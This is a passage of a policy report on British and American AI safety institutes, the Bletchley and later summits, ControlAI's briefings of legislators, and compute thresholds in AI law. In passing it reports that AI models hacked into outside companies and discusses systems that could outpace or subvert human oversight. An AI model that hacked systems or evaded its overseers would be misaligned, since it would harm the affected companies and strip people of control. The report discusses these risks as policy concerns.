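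Some people in the field disliked these arrangements. Luke Kemp, a research affiliate at CSER, was uneasy about existential risk groups trying to place staff in government. "We can't be trusted as objective and fair regulators or scholars," he said, if they had such deep ties to the bodies they wanted to regulate. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, thought the taskforce gave too much weight to industry and too little to the communities AI affects. Whittlestone shared the concern about companies and said she had been pressing for more independent experts at the summit.

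Haydn Belfield, a CSER researcher who identified as an effective altruist, doubted that lobbying had made the difference. Existential risk groups had petitioned the government for years. "I'm not sure we've gotten any better at it," he said. "I just think the world's gotten worse." His point is strong because the same lobbying had achieved much less before ChatGPT.

But few other rich countries responded to ChatGPT as Britain did. Mian told MPs that Britain was probably well ahead of most comparable countries in building its own capacity to test models. Britain had an unusually large number of safety advocates in Oxford, Cambridge and London, who could supply ideas and recruits as soon as ministers wanted them. It also had Google DeepMind's headquarters and a prime minister who was keen on technology. Events probably explain why ministers acted in 2023, and advocates help explain why they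 chose to build a team for testing frontier models.

### The Bletchley Park summit

Sunak held his AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Delegations came from 28 countries, including the United States and China. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, British officials limited the agenda to foundation models at the research frontier because other international forums already dealt with the rest of AI governance.

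Clifford, who represented Sunak in the preparations, listed the results for MPs six days after the summit. All 28 countries had signed the Bletchley declaration, a shared statement on the risks of frontier AI. They had agreed to produce a "State of the Science" report on those risks, chaired by Bengio, and South Korea and France had agreed to host further summits. Nine companies had agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. China did not take part in the testing agreement, which Clifford attributed to Chinese and Western companies having separate markets.

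Neither the declaration nor the testing agreement was binding. Clifford told MPs that the companies could "in theory" renege on the agreement and "walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered into it in good faith. He put the results near the upper end of what he and the other organisers had hoped for in the summer. An organiser might be expected to say so, but Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, an article for the Institute for Government think tank, also placed the announcements at the upper end of plausible outcomes, while calling the summit's aims narrow.

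The delegates were less worried about loss of control than the summit's critics had feared. CSIS reports that they considered current systems "relatively easily controlled" and not an existential risk. They resolved to define which decisions people should not hand over to AI, and seemed fairly confident that testing could manage the dangers of new models.

### The civil society letter and the status of bias

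Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter. Connected by Data, a campaign for public control over data, coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions. The signatories included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. They called the summit a "closed door event" that focused too much on speculative, distant dangers from frontier systems (quoted in Cantwell-Corn, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*).

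They wrote that for millions of people the harms of AI were already "felt in the here and now". Their examples were workers fired by an algorithm, borrowers profiled by postcode, and people under biometric surveillance. They objected to the guest list as much as to the agenda, because companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules while affected workers and communities had little say. They also argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks, which contradicts the idea that a government must choose between the two.

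US vice president Kamala Harris made a similar point on the first day of the summit, in a speech at the American embassy in London. If a faulty algorithm threw an elderly man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

Officials answered the letter's main complaints when they gave evidence to MPs. Clifford said unacceptable bias in an AI system was "a safety risk", and that the taskforce had opened one of the summit's discussions with a presentation on bias and social harms. Its demonstration showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when cues in the question suggested the user was working class. Mian said reports of a split between groups interested in present risks and those interested in existential ones were "massively oversold". The government had published a list of the civil society organisations that attended, and he did not think they fitted neatly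 into either group.

However, Clifford's own evidence supports part of the complaint. He told the committee that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk", and that one of the big unanswered questions was whether bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects count as safety issues. CSIS adds that most of the civil society groups in town met at the British Library because they were not on the guest list. A government researcher's talk raised class bias with ministers, but it gave the unions no say in what ministers did next.

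### A voluntary promise and three more summits

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute on the second day of the summit, with Hogarth staying on as chair. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute was to explore "all the risks", from present harms such as bias and misinformation to the "unlikely but extreme" possibility of humanity losing control of AI completely. It also got priority access to new British supercomputers.

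In 2024 the House of Commons science committee reported that, despite the testing agreement, some developers' models were still closed to the institute for testing before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee called on the next government to identify any developers that had refused. The institute could publish its findings and negotiate with companies, but it could not make them hand over a model.

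The follow-up summits moved away from catastrophic risk. Clifford had told MPs that South Korea and France agreed to host on the basis that each would hold an "AI safety summit". In Seoul, in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits beyond which they would not develop or release a model without adequate safeguards. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment, jobs and public uses of AI. Vice President JD Vance told the audience in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, though part of the British government's complaint was that the statement gave too little attention to national security.

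India held the next meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. Its organisers chose people, planet and progress as themes and set up seven working groups, one of them on safe and trusted AI. This suited many governments better than Bletchley had. Clifford had reported that the place of poorer countries came up repeatedly at Bletchley, because only a few companies in the United States, Britain and China could afford to build frontier models and everyone else would have to accept what those companies made. But Bletchley's organisers had wanted regular checks on whether companies and governments were keeping their promises, and later hosts, who choose their own agenda, have no duty to carry out those checks.

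### The British institute changes its name

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a team to work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Fortune (2025) found Kyle's message very similar to Vance's.

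Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said its focus "from the start has been on security". Hogarth had some grounds, since the head of GCHQ had joined the advisory board in 2023 and weapons and cyberattacks had always been among the institute's main concerns. But the institute's remit at its launch that year also included bias, which the taskforce had chosen to demonstrate to visiting governments at Bletchley.

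Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that other parts of the department would deal with bias, through a competition for projects that reduce discrimination and work on checking AI systems. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" by the change. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute objected to the UK institute's new defence partnership, which it saw as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI. It argued that such systems have security weaknesses of their own.

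When Kyle narrowed the institute's remit, he kept loss of control, the advocates' central concern, within it. He justified this in his letter by warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the government could not ignore this possibility. He attributed the warning to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the "State of the Science" report that countries had agreed on at the Bletchley summit.

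The renaming is the clearest case so far in which an official body kept catastrophic risk and dropped a present harm, in this case bias. Kyle presented the change as a way to protect citizens and promote growth, and neither his letter nor the press release attributes it to safety advocates, so the renaming does not show that they pushed bias out. Ethics advocates still lost a place in the best-funded part of British AI policy.

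### More money and a direct line to the prime minister

The institute has grown in influence since then without gaining legal powers. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give it binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The AI Security Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI until she moved to part-time roles at the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had earlier worked at GovAI and OpenAI.

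In October the government promised the institute another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their models. This makes a public laboratory depend on companies whose products another public body tests.

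The institute has been harder for Parliament to reach than for the prime minister. In July 2026 the Commons business and trade committee asked to meet it as part of an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The institute did not confirm a meeting until September, when it offered a date on which Parliament would not be sitting. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament." The delay may have been an administrative failure, but it left the MPs waiting for evidence on a present harm.

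On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing use of AI to build new AI models. It believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), it also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read the institute's conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on keeping humans in control.

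When Sunak heard about existential threats from three company chiefs in May 2023, he had no testing team of his own. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the institute's letter, but he could compare what they told him with the findings of civil servants who had tested frontier models. The letter was probably not the only thing that influenced him. The week before, a cyberattack had forced Britain's work and pensions department to take services offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack.

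### The American institute and its successor

The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in the same week as the Bletchley summit, and Gill mentions a debate over whether it had upstaged the British one. The US institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. It tested a model jointly with its British counterpart before release. The Commerce and State Departments also hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, in San Francisco.

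President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the institute remained. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* criticizes "censorship and regulations" introduced "under the guise of national security". Under the statement, CAISI is to be the industry's main point of contact in the government, reach voluntary testing agreements with developers, assess the AI systems of rival states, and help protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

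Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's "core mission" continued under a new name, and credited this to support from both parties, industry and the public. He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition.

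Both have a point, because the change affected some catastrophic risks differently from others. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its testers can measure whether a model helps someone plan a biological attack, so that work could go on much as before. His list does not mention loss of control, and it refers to "covert, malicious behavior" by AI systems only in connection with those from adversaries.

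| | British institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2023 | November 2023 |
| New name | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
| Loss of control | Kept | Not on the 2025 list of tasks |
| Bias | In the 2023 remit, dropped in 2025 | Not on the 2025 list of tasks |
| Access to companies' models | By agreement | By agreement |

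### The White House in 2026

A year after Lutnick's announcement, the same administration was intervening in the release of frontier models. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which describes these events, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

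Congress never passed the licensing law that Sam Altman and Senator Richard Blumenthal favoured in 2023. In June the administration used existing powers to get some of the same effect, but it published no standard that a company could meet. Under an ordinary licensing law, a developer would know what its model had to pass and could appeal against a refusal. The withdrawal shows that the US government can stop a frontier model for at least 19 days, but it created no rule that binds the next company or president.

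On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the title does not mean that the signatories were worried about machines that surpass people. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The announcement came the week after a meeting with the heads of the country's largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

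Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The commission enforces consumer protection and competition law, which critics of catastrophe warnings wanted the government to use against AI companies, so the chairman's role might lead the task force to consider present harms. The task force had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

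On 3 December the task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and agreed the accord's first deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines cover four of the accord's central goals, but the accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

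Auditors can do little until the end of January because they have no published standard to audit against, and even then a company that ignores its auditor will have broken only a promise. The Bletchley testing agreement had the same weakness. The companies may take this promise more seriously, though, because they made it to a government that had forced one of them to withdraw two models three months earlier.

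### Advocates and security concerns

In Britain, advocates and security officials worked on the same project from early on. Advocates influenced who joined the taskforce and which outside groups it worked with. Security concerns gave ministers a reason to support a public body whatever they thought about extinction or superintelligence. Clifford told MPs that private companies cannot adequately test whether a model would help with the most serious biological or cyber threats, because they do not know enough about those threats.

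Weapons and cyberattacks are therefore a poor test of the advocates' influence, since security agencies would have worried about them anyway. Loss of control is a better test because it came to government mainly through AI researchers and safety advocates. It stayed in the British institute's remit after 2025, with Bengio's report given as the reason, but it is missing from Lutnick's list. This suggests that advocates had a lasting effect in Britain but not in Washington, where Biden's institute had existed for little more than a year when Trump took office.

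The American measures of 2026 look much more like the work of security officials. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals, and the president chose an intelligence chief to lead the task force. The June order and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models came before Jacob Coxon's resignation, so the alarm in September cannot have caused them. The alarm may have hastened the accord, which came three weeks after he resigned. But Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax during those weeks, and the companies that signed had their own reasons to prefer voluntary promises to a law.

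Advocates who gain a hearing through national security may be unable to check what happens next. Mian told MPs that Britain wanted to test as openly as possible but would have to keep some national security results secret. The Trump administration has disclosed far less. In early November 2026 it was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders could not tell whether officials were testing models for loss of control.

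## Briefing legislators one by one

Britain's AI Security Institute cannot make a company hand over a model for testing, and changing that would take an act of Parliament. Few members of Parliament know enough about AI to have a firm view on the matter. In late 2024 ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, set out to brief them one at a time. Its staff had no contacts in Parliament when they started. By May 2026, 125 legislators had signed a statement on the danger, and ControlAI was helping some of them with speeches, an amendment and a bill.

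### From a cold email to a signature

Advisers begin by writing to legislators they have never met. Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, first looked for people who had already shown an interest in AI, but this was slow and reached few legislators. Writing to everyone worked better than she expected. Her account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, recommends following up "relentlessly", because silence often means only that the message is buried in a crowded inbox. Nobody got angry with her for following up, and some people thanked her.

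A legislator who agrees to meet gets a 45-minute briefing, usually from two advisers. The advisers ask the legislator to sign the campaign's statement and to name a colleague who might be interested. ControlAI then encourages supportive legislators to speak out in public and offers advice on what they do next in Parliament.

The statement has three short paragraphs. In the first, signatories say that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called the risk of extinction a global priority, many of them in 2023. In the second, they praise specialised AI and warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the third, they ask the government to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Signatories therefore don't have to predict extinction themselves, and Labour MPs who sign are asking Labour ministers to keep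 a promise they had already made.

ControlAI wants much more than the statement covers. In replies on the web forum LessWrong, where she posts as leticiagarcia, García Martínez described an independent regulator that would license the training of large models and could prohibit superintelligence. The statement mentions neither licences nor a ban, so the number of signatures does not show how many legislators support either.

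### What the adviser learned

García Martínez briefed more than 70 legislators between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using ChatGPT for simple tasks. Their offices could seldom supply the missing knowledge. One aide told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff.

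She also found that her own word did little to persuade legislators. If she opened by saying that AI might wipe out humanity, she would have to prove it on the spot to someone who had never considered the idea. So she opened with the 2023 extinction statement and handed over its list of signatories. Legislators read the list and sometimes remarked that even Bill Gates was on it. She explained how developers train AI systems, and why they cannot fully predict what the systems will do, only after that.

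Some legislators suspected that company chiefs were exaggerating the danger to attract investment, so García Martínez would point to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and to employees who had risked losing valuable shares by speaking out. Another legislator assured her that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk, since "that is what boards are for". She suggests asking anyone who says this whether boards always prevent harm.

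This way of briefing suits legislators who cannot judge the technical argument, and Goldman's advice to laypeople supports part of it. But Goldman would also have legislators ask how many experts disagree. The authorities García Martínez recommends citing are all worried about the risk, so a legislator who wanted to hear from a sceptic would have to find one with little help from an overstretched office.

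She had expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react differently, but their personal backgrounds mattered more than their party. Someone who had worked on technology law, for example, asked different questions from someone who had not. Because British legislators are polite, she paid little attention to compliments. The best signal was whether they signed, and one in three of those she and her colleagues met did.

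### From one in three to nearly one in two

By 5 May 2026, after sixteen months, ControlAI had 125 signatories, according to a later evaluation of the campaign that lgonza and a co-author published on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the other three legislatures. About three full-time advisers had recruited them through more than 160 meetings. The evaluators estimated that about 48.5% of legislators signed after a briefing.

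The two rates cover different periods and use different counting rules. García Martínez's figure of one in three runs to May 2025, while the later figure includes another year of meetings. The evaluators also left out people who supported the campaign before they met an adviser and people who signed without a meeting. Leaving out existing supporters would lower the rate if the earlier count treated them as successes, and raise it if the earlier count treated them as failures.

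Time probably explains more of the difference. Some legislators who heard the briefing in early 2025 may have signed months later. The advisers also had a year to practise, AI was in the news more often, and each new name on the list made it safer for the next person to sign. Nobody has published figures that separate these causes.

At a rate of 48.5%, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so roughly 47 of the 125 legislators who signed must have done so by some other route. Emails from the public account for few of these. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent politicians more than 10,000 messages, and the evaluators credit them with only five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with about one for every two briefings.

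### The comparison with other campaigns

The evaluators compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. Two of the eight are especially useful for comparison. Since 2020, Zero Hour, a small group founded to promote a Climate and Nature Bill, has asked members of both Houses to back the bill. Friends of the Earth launched The Big Ask in 2005 to campaign for a law requiring the government to cut carbon emissions. The monthly rates below are calculated from the evaluators' figures.

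| Campaign | Signatories | Months | Signatories per month | Staff working on Parliament | Signatories per month per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 | 7.8 | About 3 | 2.6 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 | 5.8 | About 3 | 1.9 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 66 | 3.7 | 1 to 2 | 1.9 to 3.7 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 10 to 20 | 0.5 to 1.0 |

The Westminster row gives the fairer comparison, because the other two campaigns counted only members of the UK Parliament. There, ControlAI gathered names faster than Zero Hour overall, but no faster per adviser. The Big Ask was faster than either. Its listed rate may be too low, since the government announced a climate bill only 18 months after the campaign's launch. If all 412 signatures came before that announcement, the Big Ask collected about 23 a month.

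Some campaigns also asked more of their signatories than others. MPs supported the Big Ask by signing an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that the Commons rarely debates. Zero Hour's supporters committed themselves to a particular bill. The evaluators rate ControlAI's request as equally demanding, which is generous because its statement commits nobody to any specific measure. Still, signing a statement about extinction carries some risk of ridicule, and people had told ControlAI at the outset that no legislator would do it.

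The evaluators overstate how much the newness of ControlAI's subject made its task harder. By December 2024 a British prime minister had held an international summit on frontier AI and founded an institute to test it, and the party in government had promised binding rules.

The evaluators also disclose a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and could comment on a draft. The evaluators chose the campaigns for the comparison, and they conclude by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money. Outsiders can check a published list of supporters, but the conversion rate depends on ControlAI's own record of its meetings.

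### Industry's meetings with ministers

The same evaluators counted how often British ministers met AI companies and their allies. Using official disclosures from October 2024 to December 2025, they found at least 530 meetings about AI across all departments, compared with about one for ControlAI. The science and technology department alone held 314, or about five a week. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone outside the industry had 28 combined.

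Judging by these figures, ministers seem to hear far more from companies than from anyone else. The figures are weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because a minister might meet Google about data centres or copyright. ControlAI also concentrated on backbenchers, who do not have to disclose their meetings, so the 530 and the one do not measure the same effort. The evaluators give the ratio of industry to other voices at the department as 8.7 to 1, although 314 meetings against 28 would be about 11 to 1, so they must have classified some organisations differently in the two counts. The imbalance would hurt AI ethics advocates as much as ControlAI, since their groups are outsiders too.

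### Two debates in the House of Lords

The most direct results of ControlAI's briefings were speeches. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a debate on whether advanced AI would remain controllable. According to the official record, Hansard (2026), he thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain and seek an international ban. Three weeks later the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who also thanked ControlAI, asked ministers about an international moratorium.

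Several peers used lines that García Martínez recommends for briefings because they are easy to remember. Two of these are that AI is "grown, not built" and that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work, a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In the first debate, Baroness Foster said that developers grow modern AI systems instead of building them piece by piece, and Lord Goldsmith quoted the 3%. Lord Clement-Jones used both points in the second. The peers could have heard these lines elsewhere, but the overlap suggests that they remembered the briefings. It also means that when several peers raised concerns with ministers, they were partly repeating one organisation's points.

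The peers did not simply repeat what ControlAI had told them. In the debate on the moratorium, Hansard (2026) records the Conservative Baroness Neville-Jones calling the idea "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, since President Trump would probably stand in the way. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and suggested that the government consult on whether to compel companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute. Lord Markham, a Conservative, worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda getting superintelligence first if the West held back. A few days later, another Conservative, Lord Ranger of Northwood, said that most experts expected general AI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all" (Hansard, 2026).

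Present harms also came up in the January debate that Lord Fairfax opened on loss of control. Baroness Foster raised unregulated AI toys and young people who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to chatbots. Baroness Kidron spoke about the state's dependence on American technology firms, and cited a £240 million defence contract that had just gone to Palantir. ControlAI had helped to bring about a debate that also gave other concerns parliamentary time, though only a few minutes.

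Ministers promised no legislation in either debate. Lord Leong repeated the government's line that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. He personally thought it would be very difficult to cover everything in one AI bill. Baroness Lloyd said she could not speculate about future laws.

### The amendment on emergency shutdown

On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of ControlAI, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. ControlAI had advised on the text, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, a Welsh party, co-sponsored the amendment.

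UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* would define an emergency partly by whether the minister has reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system caused or contributed to a failure or breach in an important computer network. The emergency would also have to threaten serious harm, such as large-scale disruption of infrastructure or harm to human life. The minister would then have to report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

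The evaluators claim too much when they call this the first time the UK Parliament had considered binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk. A single MP can put forward an amendment, and the Commons had not yet debated this one when they wrote. The Commons took the bill's remaining stages on 16 June and voted on three amendments, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. One of them, which would have required a strategy on foreign technology, lost by 255 votes to 77. Sobel's clause evidently did not settle the matter, because peers were still asking the government to create emergency powers of this kind in September, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

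### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI had drafted. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain, and would set up powers to monitor and restrict the work that leads to it. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, offenders could face large fines or prison, and the government would have a duty to seek a worldwide ban.

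The bill defines superintelligence by its effects, as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can displace, subvert or get round the human authorities responsible for it. This avoids measuring intelligence, but a developer might not know a system meets the definition until after building it. The powers over earlier stages of development are meant to deal with that problem, so much would depend on how the government used them.

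Sobel happened to introduce the bill on the day Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. The bill must have been drafted before then, but the publicity helped its supporters' next step. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to pursue an international agreement through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures, because its signatories explicitly asked for one.

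The government declined. It had already told reporters that it would not back the bill, though it was "exploring" narrower action on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law but does not guarantee time to pass it. Such bills very rarely succeed without the government's help. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that his proposal would nonetheless "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

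### British policy since 2024

Labour came to power in July 2024 promising binding regulation for the most powerful AI models. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had also pledged during the campaign to give the testing institute a legal basis. Eighteen months after Labour took office, Lord Clement-Jones complained in the Lords that the government had produced neither a consultation nor a draft. Ministers had not denied the risk. One of them, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in December 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But when a peer asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the minister answering cited a "regulation for growth" bill and the work of the AI Security Institute, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

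Pressure on the government grew in September, when a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. On 19 October ministers proposed adding their own clause to the cyber security bill to help the government find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says that further regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

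If Smith is right, the clause would give Lord Tarassenko and ControlAI's supporters part of what they had asked for. It is in the bill that Sobel tried to amend in March, and it fits the narrower security action that ministers mentioned in September. However, AI models had hacked into outside companies that summer, so the government had enough reason to want such powers even without lobbying.

Burnham's statement of 30 November partly matched the September letter. He plans to seek an agreement through the G20, a "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, whereas the legislators had asked for a treaty against superintelligence. He also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).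 The AI Security Institute's letter the day before more likely prompted his statement than ControlAI's briefings did, though the briefings may have made Parliament more receptive to it.

None of ControlAI's proposals has become law. The superintelligence ban remains a backbencher's bill, and 125 legislators have asked the government to keep a promise that is now more than two years old. In March 2026 ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote that the campaign had "proven" that engaging democratic institutions directly works, and that 2026 would be the year to turn its momentum into policy. Direct engagement did work if the aim was to get legislators to speak about extinction. By this report's measure, ControlAI gained access and many mentions, but no official body or binding rule can be traced to it.

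### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, an American group with similar aims, lobbied Congress for strict laws on catastrophic risk. It ran out of money and closed in 2025, before it could find out what its meetings might achieve. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides, or about 17 a month, compared with ControlAI's ten a month in Britain. They also wrote a model law that would have required developers to get licences and submit to independent audits. Three congressional offices accepted the center's changes to draft bills, including one that strengthened the powers of a safety office.

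A former employee blamed the closure on both the center and its funders. The center had hired too quickly, so some people were in the wrong jobs and the team lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. The former employee had at first blamed the funders more, but changed their mind after talking to people who knew how grants were decided.

Donors nonetheless had reasons to hold back. Funding research rarely does worse than waste money, but clumsy lobbying can make an issue partisan or help pass a bad law. American tax rules also discourage gifts to groups that mainly lobby, because donors cannot deduct them and many foundations cannot make them. The former employee estimated from published grants that less than 2% of AI safety money went to direct lobbying, but thought the true share was almost certainly higher and could be as high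 as 15%.

The former employee also admitted that nobody really knew how much difference the center had made, and complained that grant-makers favour groups with immediate, concrete results. ControlAI's briefings produce such results because each one ends in a signature or a refusal. That helps with donors, but it may tempt a campaign to collect names when a quiet change to a draft bill would achieve more.

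Some funders also worried that a meeting with one safety group would use up time an aide might have given to a better one. The former employee thought competition for aides' time was fiercer between causes than between groups with the same goal. The center's director had guessed that an average congressional aide could spare only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If that was roughly right, a single meeting about loss of control could leave an aide no time that year for a group that wanted to talk about biased hiring software.

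## Writing catastrophic risk into bills and laws

Legislators who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe still have to vote on specific wording that determines which companies a law covers, what counts as a catastrophe and what a company must do to prevent one. Companies that fail to stop a bill can still escape it through its definitions, and advocates may win a law that requires little of anyone.

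### Thresholds and definitions

Lawmakers usually identify frontier models by the amount of computing that went into training them. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training an AI model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word fragment) it is trained on. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ operations and California's law at 10²⁶, so only the EU's rules cover this model.

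Drafters like to use computing power to gauge a model's danger because a developer can measure it before anyone knows what the model can do. But it is a poor guide because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power.

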